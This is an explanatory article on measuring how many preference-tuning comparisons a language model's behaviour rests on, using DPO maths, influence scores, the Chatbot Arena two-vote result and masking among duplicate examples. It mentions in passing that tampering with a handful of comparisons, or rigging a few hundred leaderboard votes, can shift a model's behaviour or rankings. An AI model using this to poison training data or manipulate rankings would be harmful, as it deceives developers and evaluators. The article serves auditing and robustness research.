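# Finding learned behaviours that rest on only a handful of training comparisons

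## What it means for a behaviour to rest on a few comparisons

Preference tuning is a late stage in training a language model. Developers first train the model to predict text, then usually on instructions paired with good replies, and after that on comparisons. A comparison consists of a prompt, two answers to it, and a label marking the better answer. A chatbot's tone, the length of its answers and the requests it refuses can all come from this stage.

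Sets of training comparisons are large. Lambert's *Lecture 2*, part of a course on the subject, gives about a million prompts as a typical budget. But even in a large set, a particular behaviour can rest on only a few comparisons. If a model learned a habit from five comparisons, a single careless annotator could have caused it, and deleting one batch of data could remove it.

### How a model learns from comparisons

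In Lambert's example, the prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One answer explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones, while the other is a vague remark about light and the atmosphere. An annotator, who may be a person or another AI model, picks the first.

Training uses very little of the annotator's judgement. *Preference Data*, a textbook chapter by Lambert, explains that annotators often record how strongly they prefer an answer, on a scale of five or eight points, but developers commonly reduce this to a binary label. The preferred answer also only has to be better than the other one, so both can be wrong.

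To turn such labels into something a model can optimise, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical rule from 1952. Each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a score $r(x,y)$, and the chance that answer $y_1$ beats answer $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Only the difference between scores matters. Scores of 2 and 1 give the first answer a 73% chance of winning, and so do scores of 12 and 11.

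A reward model is a network that learns these scores. Developers typically take a language model and add a final layer that outputs a single number. They then adjust its parameters $\phi$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x_i,y_i^w)-r_\phi(x_i,y_i^l)\big).$$

Here $N$ is the number of comparisons, $x_i$ is the prompt in comparison $i$, $y_i^w$ is the answer labelled better (the winner), and $y_i^l$ is the other answer (the loser). The loss falls as winners score further above losers. After this comes reinforcement learning, in which the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty of strength $\beta$ keeps the language model close to the version it started from, called the reference model.

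Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the separate reward model. The best possible solution to that reinforcement-learning problem has a known form: the reference model's probability for each answer, multiplied by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving this for $r$ expresses the score through the language model's own probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. What remains is the DPO loss:

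$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i^w\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^w\mid x_i)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i^l\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^l\mid x_i)}\right).$$

$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained, with parameters $\theta$, gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the same probability under the reference model. The loss has the same form as before, but an answer's score is now $\beta$ times the log of $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, the factor by which tuning has changed the answer's probability. In *Lecture 6*, Lambert names OLMo 3 and SmolLM 3 among the 2025 models trained with DPO, though he thinks most labs can now reach higher peak performance with other methods.

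The comparisons do not all count equally. Rafailov and colleagues showed that each comparison raises the probability of its winner and lowers that of its loser with a weight proportional to $\sigma(-m)$, where the margin $m$ is the winner's score minus the loser's. If the model already ranks a pair correctly by a margin of 3, $\sigma(-m)$ is about 0.05. If the annotator had mislabelled the same pair, the margin would be −3 and $\sigma(-m)$ about 0.95. So a wrong label that contradicts what the model has learned elsewhere can count about twenty times as much in the next update as the correct label would have.

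### Support size

To ask how many comparisons a behaviour rests on, one first needs a number for the behaviour. Call it the behaviour score, $B$: for instance, the share of 500 fixed prompts that the model refuses to answer. Let $D$ be the full set of comparisons and $D\setminus S$ what is left after someone removes a subset $S$. Training also involves chance, in the starting values of any new parameters and in the order of the data, so write $\xi$ for all of that and let $\bar{B}(D)=\mathbb{E}_\xi[B(D,\xi)]$ be the average score over many training runs on the same data. For a threshold $\tau$ below $\bar{B}(D)$, the support size is

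$$k(\tau)=\min\{\,|S| : S\subseteq D,\ \bar{B}(D\setminus S)<\tau\,\}.$$

In words, it is the smallest number of comparisons whose removal brings the average score below the threshold. If no subset achieves this, the behaviour has no finite support in $D$.

The closest precedent comes from image classification, where *Datamodels* (2022), by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, defines the "data support" of a test image as the smallest set of training images whose removal makes newly trained classifiers get that test image wrong on average. Classification has a natural cut-off because an answer is either right or wrong, but a refusal rate doesn't, so anyone who reports a support size for a refusal rate must also report the chosen cut-off, $\tau$. For example, lowering refusals from 90% to below 80% may take four removals, while lowering them to below 20% may take four hundred.

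Averaging over runs matters because retraining on identical data can give a different model. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, describe a training run as one draw from a distribution of possible models. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, split each measured output into the average for that dataset and a deviation due to chance. To compare the sizes of the two, they retrained models on many random subsets of the training data, with several random seeds per subset. For a small image classifier, the variance due to chance was 3.43 times the variance due to changing the data. For two language tasks, the ratios were 0.19 and 0.39. None of these experiments used preference tuning, and the ratios may well differ there, but the problem is the same. If retraining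 on the same comparisons gives refusal rates anywhere between 80% and 95%, then a fall from 92% to 84% in a single run without a suspect batch is no evidence that the batch raised the refusal rate.

An average over training runs can also hide how much the runs vary. In a toy regression, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found one data point whose removal shifted the mean prediction only modestly but made predictions far more variable from run to run. A behaviour can be fragile in the same way, present in most training runs but absent in a few, and the definition above would miss it. A stricter auditor could replace the average with the share of runs in which the score stays above $\tau$.

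### Twelve comparisons about locks

Counting the comparisons on each topic is not a reliable way to find fragile behaviours. Suppose, as an invented example, that a tuning set holds 10,000 comparisons, of which 12 concern picking locks, and that the annotator preferred a refusal in all 12. After tuning, the model refuses 90% of lock-picking requests, and the threshold is 50%. These figures do not establish that the support size is 12.

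It depends on where the refusals come from. Perhaps the reference model already refused 85% of such requests. Then removing the 12 comparisons would change little, and so might removing all 10,000. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, give a formula that makes this precise. If winners and losers are independent draws, the model that minimises the DPO loss satisfies

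$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x),$$

where $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the frequencies of an answer among the winners and the losers. When the two frequencies are equal for every answer, the ratio is 1 and the reference model's behaviour passes through untouched. It is therefore worth measuring the behaviour score on the reference model before anything else, which requires no retraining at all.

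Or perhaps the reference model refused only 10% of lock-picking requests, but the tuning set also holds 900 comparisons in which annotators preferred the response that refused a request about burglary, hacking or weapons. The formula treats each prompt in isolation, but a real network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so what it learns about burglary can carry over to locks. Without the 12 comparisons, the refusal rate might still be 80%, and the behaviour might rest on hundreds of comparisons, few of which mention a lock.

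Removing the 12 comparisons shows that the support is small only if the rate then drops below 50%. Even then, 12 is an upper limit, because removing just four of them, or three comparisons on another topic that nobody checked, might also bring the rate below 50%.

### Removal, training alone, and flipped labels

Support size measures necessity, or how many comparisons must be removed for the behaviour to disappear. People often confuse this with sufficiency, which is whether a set of comparisons would produce the behaviour if the model trained on nothing else. In the version of the example with 900 others, the 12 lock-picking comparisons may well be sufficient, but removing them changes almost nothing. Comparisons can also be necessary without being sufficient. Three comparisons might teach the model to treat lock-picking as a kind of burglary, which leads to refusals only because hundreds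 of others taught it to refuse help with burglary. So if an auditor trains a model on only a suspicious batch and the behaviour appears, this shows that the batch could have caused the behaviour, but not that deleting the batch would remove it.

It can be unclear which comparisons are necessary for a behaviour, because the smallest set whose removal would change it may not be unique. In *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023) looked for such sets of training points in simple text classifiers. They warned that removing any one of several distinct sets might flip the same prediction, and that the set could depend on the seed when training is randomised.

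Another measure is the number of labels someone would have to flip to reverse a result, which is usually smaller than the number of comparisons they would have to remove. In a plain vote of 60 to 40, changing the winner takes 21 removals but only 11 flips. For a model that learns with a logistic loss, the gap can be much wider. Removing a comparison that the model ranks correctly by margin $m$ takes away a contribution of weight $\sigma(-m)$. Flipping its label also adds a contribution of weight $\sigma(m)$ in the opposite direction, and the two weights always sum to 1. At a margin of zero, one flip therefore has the effect of two removals, as in the vote. At a margin of 3, it has the effect of about 21, at least on the model's immediate response.

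Yang, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, compared relabelling training examples with removing them, using logistic-regression classifiers. To flip one prediction, their method had to relabel an average of 67 examples or remove 440 for loan defaults, 139 or 637 for film reviews, and 49 or 412 for hate speech. The classifiers had one label per example, and an approximation chose the sets, so the exact ratios should not be expected to hold for preference tuning. Relabelling probably still takes fewer examples than removal there, since the loss has the same form. A large support size therefore gives little assurance against flipped labels, as *Datamodels* also notes for images.

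### When a small support is a problem

Annotators make mistakes, and some pairs are so close that the label is nearly arbitrary. If 5% of labels are wrong and a model has a thousand behaviours that each rest on a single comparison, about fifty of those behaviours come from wrong labels.

Deleting data can also remove a behaviour that rests on a few comparisons, though random deletion is unlikely to. If a behaviour rests on five comparisons and someone discards a random tenth of the data, the chance of losing all five is about one in 100,000. But the five are unlikely to be scattered at random. They may come from one annotator with an unusual opinion, one week's delivery, or one website whose users later ask for their data to be deleted. Lambert notes that data buyers expect to throw out a larger share of the early batches in a contract because of poor quality, so whole batches are routinely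 lost. Someone who wants to tamper with the behaviour also needs access to only a handful of comparisons.

Developers can also easily lose a good behaviour without noticing if it rests on only a few comparisons. They rebuild their data for each new model and test only for the problems they thought of. If five comparisons taught the model to mention a dangerous drug interaction, and a quality filter removes them from the next dataset, the next model loses the warning. Outsiders are poorly placed to catch this. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, describes the link from preference data to behaviour as largely unaudited, partly because companies keep their tuning process closed.

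A small support is not bad in itself. For example, a model may have learned which of two similarly named villages has the railway station from a single, correctly labelled comparison. The support size is 1 because the fact is rare, and nothing needs fixing. In the work on removal, Yang and colleagues wrote that small sets seem to indicate fragility, but that they had not formalised or tested this idea. A small support is best taken as a reason to read the comparisons in it, which doesn't take long.

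### Why nobody can simply search

The definition suggests a procedure: remove every possible subset, retrain, and see which is the smallest that works. The number of ways to choose 10 comparisons from 10,000 is

$$\binom{10{,}000}{10}\approx 2.7\times 10^{33}.$$

At a billion retrainings per second, this would take nearly $10^{17}$ years. Pairs alone number about 50 million.

Measuring the effect of removing even one comparison takes many training runs, because results vary from one retraining to the next. *LoRIF* (2026), a paper on attribution methods for large models, includes a test that removes 50 training examples, one at a time, from a small language model's data. Averaging over 50 seeds brought the total to 2,550 training runs. The same protocol for all 10,000 comparisons would need about half a million runs, and it could still miss a behaviour that rests on near-duplicates, because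 removing one has little effect while the others remain.

Researchers therefore estimate the support size. They rank the training examples by a measure that takes little compute, most often an influence score, which approximates how the result would change if one example counted slightly less in training. Then they remove the highest-ranked examples and retrain a few times to check whether the behaviour disappears. The ranking can be unreliable, and *f-INE* (2025) reports that influence scores shift from one random seed to the next. But if the behaviour disappears on average after 40 removals, the support size is at most 40, even if the ranking was poor. If the behaviour persists, there may be no small support, or the ranking may have picked the wrong 40 examples.

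## The two votes that decide first place on Chatbot Arena

The method of ranking examples, removing the highest-ranked ones and retraining is easiest to test where retraining takes seconds and always gives the same result. Leaderboards of language models meet both conditions. On Chatbot Arena, the best-known leaderboard, a visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The Bradley–Terry model then turns the votes into one score per language model. Each vote has the same parts as a comparison used in preference tuning, and fitting the scores minimises the same loss as training a reward model, although the votes rank finished models instead of training them.

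In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found that removing two votes from a public set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes was enough to change which model ranked first.

### The influence of one vote

Finding such votes without trying every subset requires an estimate of each vote's effect on the gap between two models' scores. For the Bradley–Terry model, this estimate takes a few lines to derive.

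Let $\theta_i$ be the score of model $i$. In vote $n$, let $m_n$ be the winner's score minus the loser's, which is negative if the lower-scored model won. Give each vote a weight $w_n$, equal to 1 if the vote counts and 0 if someone has removed it. The fitted scores minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta,w) = -\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n\log\sigma(m_n).$$

When all weights are 1, this is the reward-model loss (apart from the constant $1/N$), except that each model's score is a single adjustable number instead of a network's output. Only differences between scores matter, so Huang and colleagues fix one model's score at 0.

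Let $x_n$ be the vector with 1 in the winner's position, −1 in the loser's and 0 everywhere else, so that $m_n = x_n^\top\theta$. At the minimum the gradient is zero, which means

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n\,\sigma(-m_n)\,x_n = 0.$$

The factor $\sigma(-m_n)$ is the vote's residual, the fitted model's probability for the result that didn't happen. The same weight appears in the DPO update.

If $w_n$ now changes slightly, the scores must shift to keep the sum at zero. Differentiating with respect to $w_n$ gives

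$$\sigma(-m_n)\,x_n - H\,\frac{\partial\theta}{\partial w_n} = 0,\qquad H=\sum_{k=1}^{N}\sigma(m_k)\,\sigma(-m_k)\,x_k x_k^\top,$$

with the sum for $H$ taken at full weights. Solving for the derivative, and taking the difference between models $i$ and $j$, gives the influence score of vote $n$ on the gap $\theta_i-\theta_j$:

$$\psi_n = (e_i-e_j)^\top H^{-1}x_n\;\sigma(-m_n),$$

where $e_i$ has a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. (The fixed score drops out of all these vectors and of $H$.) Removing the vote takes its weight from 1 to 0, so to first order the gap changes by $-\psi_n$. For a set of votes, the estimate is minus the sum of their influence scores.

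A vote's influence is therefore the product of how surprising the result was and how sensitive the gap is to that match-up, given by $(e_i-e_j)^\top H^{-1}x_n$. This second factor shrinks as votes accumulate, because $H$ is a sum over all of them.

### Why upsets matter most

In an even match, the residual is 0.5 whichever model wins. If one model is two score units stronger, the fitted model gives it an 88% chance of winning. The residual is 0.12 if the stronger model wins and 0.88 if it loses, about seven times as large.

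Suppose strong models A and B have each played 100 matches against a weak model C and none against each other. A won 88 and B won 87. A's score is $\log(88/12)=1.99$ above C's, and B's is $\log(87/13)=1.90$ above C's, so A leads B by 0.09. By the formula, removing one of B's losses raises B's score by about 0.077, while removing one of A's wins lowers A's by about 0.011.

Exact refits give the same result. Without two of its losses, B has a record of 87 to 11 and a score of 2.07, which puts it first. Producing the same swap by removing A's wins would require removing eight. An auditor who wants the smallest set of votes that changes the leader should therefore look first at the runner-up's losses to weak models.

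The formula Huang and colleagues print has an extra factor, $\sigma(m_n)\sigma(-m_n)$, which the derivation doesn't produce. With that factor, an upset would count for less than a result in an even match (0.09 against 0.125, before the match-up factor). The votes they found were extreme upsets, so the error is probably only in the text.

### A method from economics

Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020) developed the search method before the leaderboards existed. In *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, they used it to check whether the conclusions of economic studies depend on a small part of the sample. They defined the Maximum Influence Perturbation as the largest change in a result from removing at most a given fraction of the data. Finding it exactly would again mean trying every subset.

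The Approximate Maximum Influence Perturbation estimates the effect of removing a set of data points as the sum of their influence scores. Under this approximation, the worst set of $k$ points is the $k$ points with the largest scores in the relevant direction, so finding it only requires fitting the model once, computing an influence score for each point, and sorting the scores.

Broderick and colleagues' most striking case was a trial of microcredit in Mexico with about 16,500 households. The estimated effect on household business profit was −4.55 dollars per fortnight (adjusted for purchasing power), with a standard error of 5.88. One household had an influence of 4.95 on that estimate. When they removed it and reran the regression, the estimate became +0.4. After they removed 15 households, it was +7.03 with a standard error of 2.55, which changed the result from no significant effect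 to a significant benefit.

The original estimate was already statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the change of sign alone is less alarming than it sounds. Other results were more troubling. In a study of the Oregon Medicaid programme, removing less than 1% of the sample reversed the sign of some estimated health effects, and several of the overturned results in the paper had small standard errors. But some results in the same collection of studies still held when 5% or even 10% of the sample was removed.

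*Could dropping a few cells change the takeaways from differential expression?* (Shiffman, Giordano and Broderick, 2023) applies the method to gene expression data, including rankings of gene sets. The authors note that the approximation is most accurate when few cells are dropped, because it extrapolates from the original weights. This suits an audit for fragile results, where dropping many cells is of little interest.

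### Searching a leaderboard

Huang and colleagues adapted the method to leaderboards. The set of the top $k$ models changes only if a model inside it swaps order with one outside it, so the question reduces to a list of pairs. With $M$ models there are $k(M-k)$ such pairs, and for first place there are $M-1$. The algorithm then runs as follows:

1. Fit the scores on all votes and order the pairs by score gap, smallest first, since close pairs are the easiest to swap.
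2. For the first pair, compute the influence score of every vote on the gap, including votes between other models.
3. Pick the votes whose removal would shrink the gap most, up to a limit such as 1% of the data, and add up their influence scores to predict the new gap.
4. If the predicted gap is negative, refit without those votes. If the order really has changed, stop and report the votes. Otherwise go on to the next pair.

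Running the method on about 50,000 votes took under three minutes on a personal computer. The method can also replace the plain influence score with a one-step Newton estimate, which corrects for votes that have an unusually large effect on their own predictions.

To handle ties, Chatbot Arena counts each decisive vote as two games with the same result and each tie as one win for each side. All the votes the method removed from Chatbot Arena were decisive.

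Huang and colleagues applied the search to several leaderboards. Three of them work like Chatbot Arena: Vision Arena covers questions about images, Webdev Arena covers web pages, and Search Arena covers models that search the web. MT-bench is a fixed set of 80 questions, each with follow-up turns. For Chatbot Arena and MT-bench, they also used votes from a language model judge. For comparison, they added basketball and tennis results, which fit the same statistical model.

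| Dataset | Judge | Removals that changed first place | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | people | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | match results | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Chatbot Arena | language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | people | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | people | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | people | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
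| MT-bench | language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| ATP tennis | match results | 6 of 278 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench | people | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

Lower places on Chatbot Arena can be just as fragile. Removing three votes changed which models were in the top five, and removing just one changed the top ten. Changing the top three required removing 29. Every removed vote involved at least one of the two models that swapped.

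Neither human nor machine judges gave consistently more robust rankings. On Chatbot Arena, rankings based on human votes were more fragile for first place but slightly less fragile for the top three. On MT-bench, rankings based on machine votes were more fragile throughout.

### The two votes

In one of the two Chatbot Arena votes, the visitor asked how to make Python classes that other people can install with the tool pip. A version of GPT-4 gave full instructions with code, from laying out the folders to publishing the package. The visitor preferred the answer from Vicuna-13B, a much weaker open model, which gave a short outline that broke off in the middle.

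In the other vote, a computer science student wanted ideas for challenging C++ projects to put on a CV. GPT-4 suggested a memory allocator, a compiler and a physics engine, among others. StripedHyena-Nous-7B, ranked 45th, won with a list of chatbots, recommendation systems and other projects that had no particular connection to C++.

The paper is inconsistent about which GPT-4 version lost these two votes. In one passage of the main text, GPT-4-1106-preview lost them and rose from second to first when they were removed. But in the appendix records, which include the full answers, GPT-4-0125-preview lost both. Removing a model's losses can never lower it against any rival, so if the records are right, GPT-4-0125-preview overtook GPT-4-1106-preview for first place, although other passages give the opposite order. In either case, removing two votes was enough to change which model ranked first.

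The two votes may have been mistakes. Huang and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to compare the answers in each. It rated the difference between them at 4.5 and 5 on a five-point scale, and both times predicted that a typical user would prefer GPT-4's answer. In *Study*, an MIT News article about the work, Broderick suggested that such voters may have misclicked, not paid attention, or not known which answer was better.

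That is plausible, but the method would turn up votes that look like mistakes anyway, because it searches for influential votes and upsets have large residuals, which make them influential. In the invented example, the fitted model gives C about a 12% chance of beating a model two units stronger, and any two of B's 13 defeats would have ranked as the most influential votes. Someone who deleted those two as errors but kept A's 12 defeats would be favouring B. A fair clean-up would have to apply the same test to every model's votes, without knowing how each deletion affects the ranking.

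The text of these votes also did not affect the result, because the Bradley–Terry model receives only the names of the two models and the winner. Any other vote for Vicuna-13B over the same GPT-4 version would have had the same influence. Huang and colleagues therefore note that the set of votes they found may not be unique.

### A small margin or few sources

Removing two votes can change which model ranks first either because the gap between the top two models is tiny or because single votes are very influential. The number of removals needed is roughly the gap divided by the influence of the strongest votes.

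In the invented example, A and B are nearly tied. Each score is based on 100 matches, and removing two of them moves B's score by only 0.17, but that is enough to change their order. Now suppose a newcomer, D, has played only four matches, all against B, and won three. Its score is well above B's, by $\log 3 = 1.1$, but removing its three wins leaves one defeat and no evidence of strength. Both results have a small support size, the first because A and B are so close, even though both are well measured, and the second because there is so little data on D.

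Chatbot Arena resembles A and B. GPT-4-1106-preview had taken part in more matches than any other model in the data, and GPT-4-0125-preview in a sizeable number. The clearest evidence is that when Huang and colleagues deleted a random 1% of the votes, the leader changed in 23 of 100 tries. If first place depended on two particular votes, a deletion of that size would remove both only about once in 10,000 tries. Even when they deleted a random 0.1%, about 57 votes, the leader changed in 3% of tries. Many different sets of votes could therefore change the leader, as one would expect in a near-tie. On all the other datasets, random deletion of 1% never changed the leader.

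Another test by Huang and colleagues supports this. When they took out every match of the model they list as second, GPT-4-1106-preview, changing the leader required removing 38 votes instead of 2. When they took out all matches of the models in second to fifth place, it required removing 63. A wider gap made first place harder to overturn, though 63 votes is still only about 0.1% of the original data.

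The same distinction matters for a behaviour score. If removing two comparisons lowers a model's refusal rate from 51% to 49%, and the threshold $\tau$ is 50%, the support size is two, but the behaviour has barely changed. If removing five lowers the rate from 90% to 20%, the behaviour did rest on those five. A support size is therefore hard to interpret unless the auditor also reports how far the score moved. A curve of the score against the number of removals is better still, because it shows a near-tie as a gentle slope that crosses the threshold early.

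### Why more votes do not settle it

One might expect large datasets to be safe. Broderick and colleagues showed that this is only partly true. Let $\Delta$ be the change needed to overturn a result, and define the noise as

$$\hat\sigma_\psi=\sqrt{N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\psi_n^2}.$$

According to the approximation, removing a fraction $\alpha$ of the data can overturn the result exactly when $\Delta/\hat\sigma_\psi$ is no larger than a threshold that depends on $\alpha$ and the shape of the distribution of influence scores. The threshold is never above $\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)}$. For $\alpha=1\%$, this upper limit is about 0.1, and the threshold itself is about 0.027 if the influence scores are normally distributed.

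The standard error of the result is roughly $\hat\sigma_\psi/\sqrt{N}$, which shrinks as data accumulate even though the noise $\hat\sigma_\psi$ does not. With 57,477 votes, $\sqrt{N}$ is about 240, so on the bell-curve assumption, removing a carefully chosen 1% of the votes could overturn a lead of six standard errors. Random sampling could not plausibly explain a lead that large, but the standard error doesn't measure how much the result would change without a particular group of voters who agree with one another.

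This result concerns a fixed percentage, though, and 1% of a million comparisons is 10,000. For a fixed gap, the number of votes needed to overturn it grows roughly in proportion to the data. A larger dataset therefore gives some protection against a handful of bad labels, as long as the new data bear on the same question and the gap does not shrink.

LMArena, which runs Chatbot Arena, makes some allowance for near-ties by also publishing approximate ranks. These are based on bootstrap confidence intervals, which come from refitting on many random resamples of the votes. Huang and colleagues checked these ranks too and found that, on some leaderboards, removing a small, targeted set of votes made a model lose sole possession of first place.

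Their comparison with other kinds of tampering also shows how much targeting matters. They cite Zhao and colleagues, who replaced 10% of votes with random ones and moved two models by up to five ranks. They also cite Min and colleagues, who found that adding a few hundred rigged votes to 1.7 million could significantly change the top of the ranking.

### Why MT-bench held up better

MT-bench was the only language-model leaderboard where changing the leader required removing more than 1% of the votes. Removing 92 of the human judges' votes put Claude-v1 ahead of GPT-4. Huang and colleagues suggest that this may be because MT-bench uses carefully written questions, meant to separate strong models from weak ones in mathematics, reasoning and writing, and expert judges, most of them graduate students.

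The expert judges can't be the whole explanation, because even with a language model as judge, changing first place on MT-bench required removing 1.7% of the votes. That is several times the share for any of the crowdsourced sites. The curated questions may be the reason, but MT-bench also compares only six models, and GPT-4 may have been well ahead of the other five. Separating these explanations would require testing the same closely matched models on both sets of questions. The tennis data, where the figure was 2.2%, suggest that a clear leader can make first place this hard to change without any curated questions.

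For sites like Chatbot Arena, Huang and colleagues recommend asking voters how confident they are, filtering out prompts that do not distinguish between models, and having mediators check the votes. If two models are equally good, none of these steps will produce a stable order, and a tie is the accurate result.

### What the refit proves

Every change of leader in the table is certain. Huang and colleagues used influence scores only to choose which votes to remove, then refitted the model without those votes and compared the resulting scores. In all nine datasets, removing the chosen votes changed the leader. These changes can't be retraining noise, because the Bradley–Terry loss is convex and has a single minimum (given enough connected matches), so refitting on the same votes always gives the same scores.

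Failing to find such a set proves much less. The method checks only the set with the largest summed influence, and that sum can be wrong, especially when similar votes mask one another. So 92 is an upper limit on the support size for MT-bench, and a smaller set may exist. Calling MT-bench robust at 1% means only that the search found no such set below that level.

On a leaderboard, an auditor could check every very small set of votes directly. Votes with the same winner and the same loser are interchangeable, so 60 models allow at most 3,540 kinds of decisive vote. To find out whether removing a single decisive vote can change the leader, the auditor would remove one vote of each kind in turn and refit the ranking each time.

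### From leaderboards to reward models

A reward model has the same loss, and its influence score has the same form. The gradient of the margin $m_n$ with respect to the network's parameters replaces the vector $x_n$, which records which models were compared, and the gradient of whatever the auditor wants to explain replaces $e_i-e_j$. The residual $\sigma(-m_n)$ stays, so surprising labels still get the most weight at any given moment in training. As with near-ties on the leaderboard, if a reward model scores two answers almost equally, a few comparisons may decide which one it prefers, and that preference may matter very little.

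But retraining a network is noisy, so it can't give the same certainty as the refit. Even if the auditor trains several times with the suspect comparisons and several times without them, the result is a statistical estimate rather than a proof. Each run may also take hours instead of seconds. $H$ is a 59-by-59 matrix for 60 models, but it would have billions of rows and columns for a large network, so attribution methods have to approximate it.

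A reward model also takes the text of each comparison as input, so two comparisons with the same label can change it in different ways. This makes it impossible to check comparisons exhaustively by kind. But reading the nominated comparisons is more informative than it was for the two Chatbot Arena votes, because the wording of those votes had no effect.

Residuals may be misleading for a neural network. A leaderboard has only one number per model and can't fit an odd result, so a surprising vote keeps its large residual however long the fitting runs. But a network with enough parameters and enough passes through the data can memorise a mislabelled comparison, which makes the comparison's margin positive and moves its residual towards zero. An influence score computed at the end of training may then be small, even if the comparison changed the model considerably during training.

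Huang and colleagues did not test a reward model or a tuned language model. Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist at Northwestern University who was not involved in the work, told MIT News that seeing how few preferences could change a fine-tuned model might lead to more careful ways of collecting them. We cannot work out how few from the leaderboard result, because the number depends on margins and on overlap between comparisons, which differ from one tuning set to the next.

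## How duplicated examples hide one another, and how redundancy is measured

When several training examples teach the same thing, removing any one of them changes little because the others make up for the loss. An audit that scores examples one at a time can therefore rate them all as unimportant, even if the result would collapse if they were all removed. Statisticians call this masking and first encountered it decades ago when searching for outliers. It happens even in a regression small enough to work by hand.

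### Two points that cover for each other

Fit a line through the origin, $y=\beta x$, to 20 points at $x=1$, $y=-0.5$ and two points at $x=10$, $y=10$. Least squares gives the slope

$$\hat\beta=\frac{\sum_i x_iy_i}{\sum_i x_i^2}=\frac{-10+200}{20+200}=0.864.$$

Removing one of the far points gives a slope of $90/120=0.75$, and removing both gives $-10/20=-0.5$. The positive slope therefore depends entirely on those two points, but removing only one barely changes it.

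An auditor could not detect this from influence scores. In this model, removing point $i$ lowers the slope, to first order, by $x_ir_i/\sum_j x_j^2$, where $r_i=y_i-\hat\beta x_i$ is the point's residual. Each far point has a residual of 1.364, so its estimated effect is 0.062. Subtracting both effects from the fitted slope gives a predicted slope of 0.74 after both removals, but the true slope is −0.5. Removing any of the other 20 points raises the slope, so an auditor who relied on summed scores would conclude that no set of removals could make it negative.

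Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, give an exact formula that shows where the estimate goes wrong. For any set $S$ of removed points,

$$\hat\beta-\hat\beta_{-S}=\frac{\sum_{i\in S}x_ir_i}{\sum_{i\notin S}x_i^2}.$$

For the two far points this is $27.27/20=1.364$. The sum of influence scores divides the same numerator by 220, the total for the full data, instead of by the 20 that remain, so it is too small by a factor of 11.

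A point's leverage, $h_i=x_i^2/\sum_j x_j^2$, is its share of that denominator. Each far point has a leverage of 0.455, and each of the others has 0.005. The exact effect of removing a single point is its influence score divided by $1-h_i$. For a far point this is $0.062/0.545=0.114$, which matches the fall from 0.864 to 0.75.

Even the exact effects of removing each far point alone don't add up to the effect of removing both. Their sum predicts a slope of 0.64, which is too high. Once the first far point is removed, the second has a leverage of 0.83, and its residual rises from 1.36 to 2.5. Removing it then lowers the slope by 1.25, eleven times as much as removing it first would have.

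Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, proved that the sum of two such points' exact single effects can understate their joint effect by any factor. As the points move further out together, the sum tends to zero, but the joint effect does not (except by coincidence). With both points at $x=y=100$ in the example, the single effects add up to 0.003 and the joint effect is 1.50.

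Redundancy makes summed influence scores too large when someone adds data and too small when someone removes it. Some papers describe the first error. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) reports that near-duplicates each look highly influential, and that summing their scores overstates their combined effect. Starting from the 20 points alone, adding one far point raises the slope by 1.25, and adding the second raises it by only another 0.11. A search for fragile behaviours removes data, so summing scores will tend to underestimate the combined effect.

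### Two near-identical comparisons

For a preference-tuning version, suppose that only two comparisons in a tuning set bear on whether a reply about a painkiller should state the maximum dose. They are near-identical, and in both the annotator preferred the reply with the dose. Let $m$ be the reward model's margin for that reply, and suppose that training minimises

$$-2\log\sigma(m)+0.05\,m^2.$$

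The second term is a mild penalty that keeps $m$ at zero when there is no evidence. The minimum is at $m=2.13$, which gives the reply with the dose an 89% chance of winning. Without one of the two comparisons the chance is still 84%, and without both it is 50%. The two influence scores add up to 0.73, which predicts that removing both comparisons would leave a margin of 1.39 and a chance of 80%. With ten copies instead of two, removing one would lower the chance by only about 0.3 percentage points.

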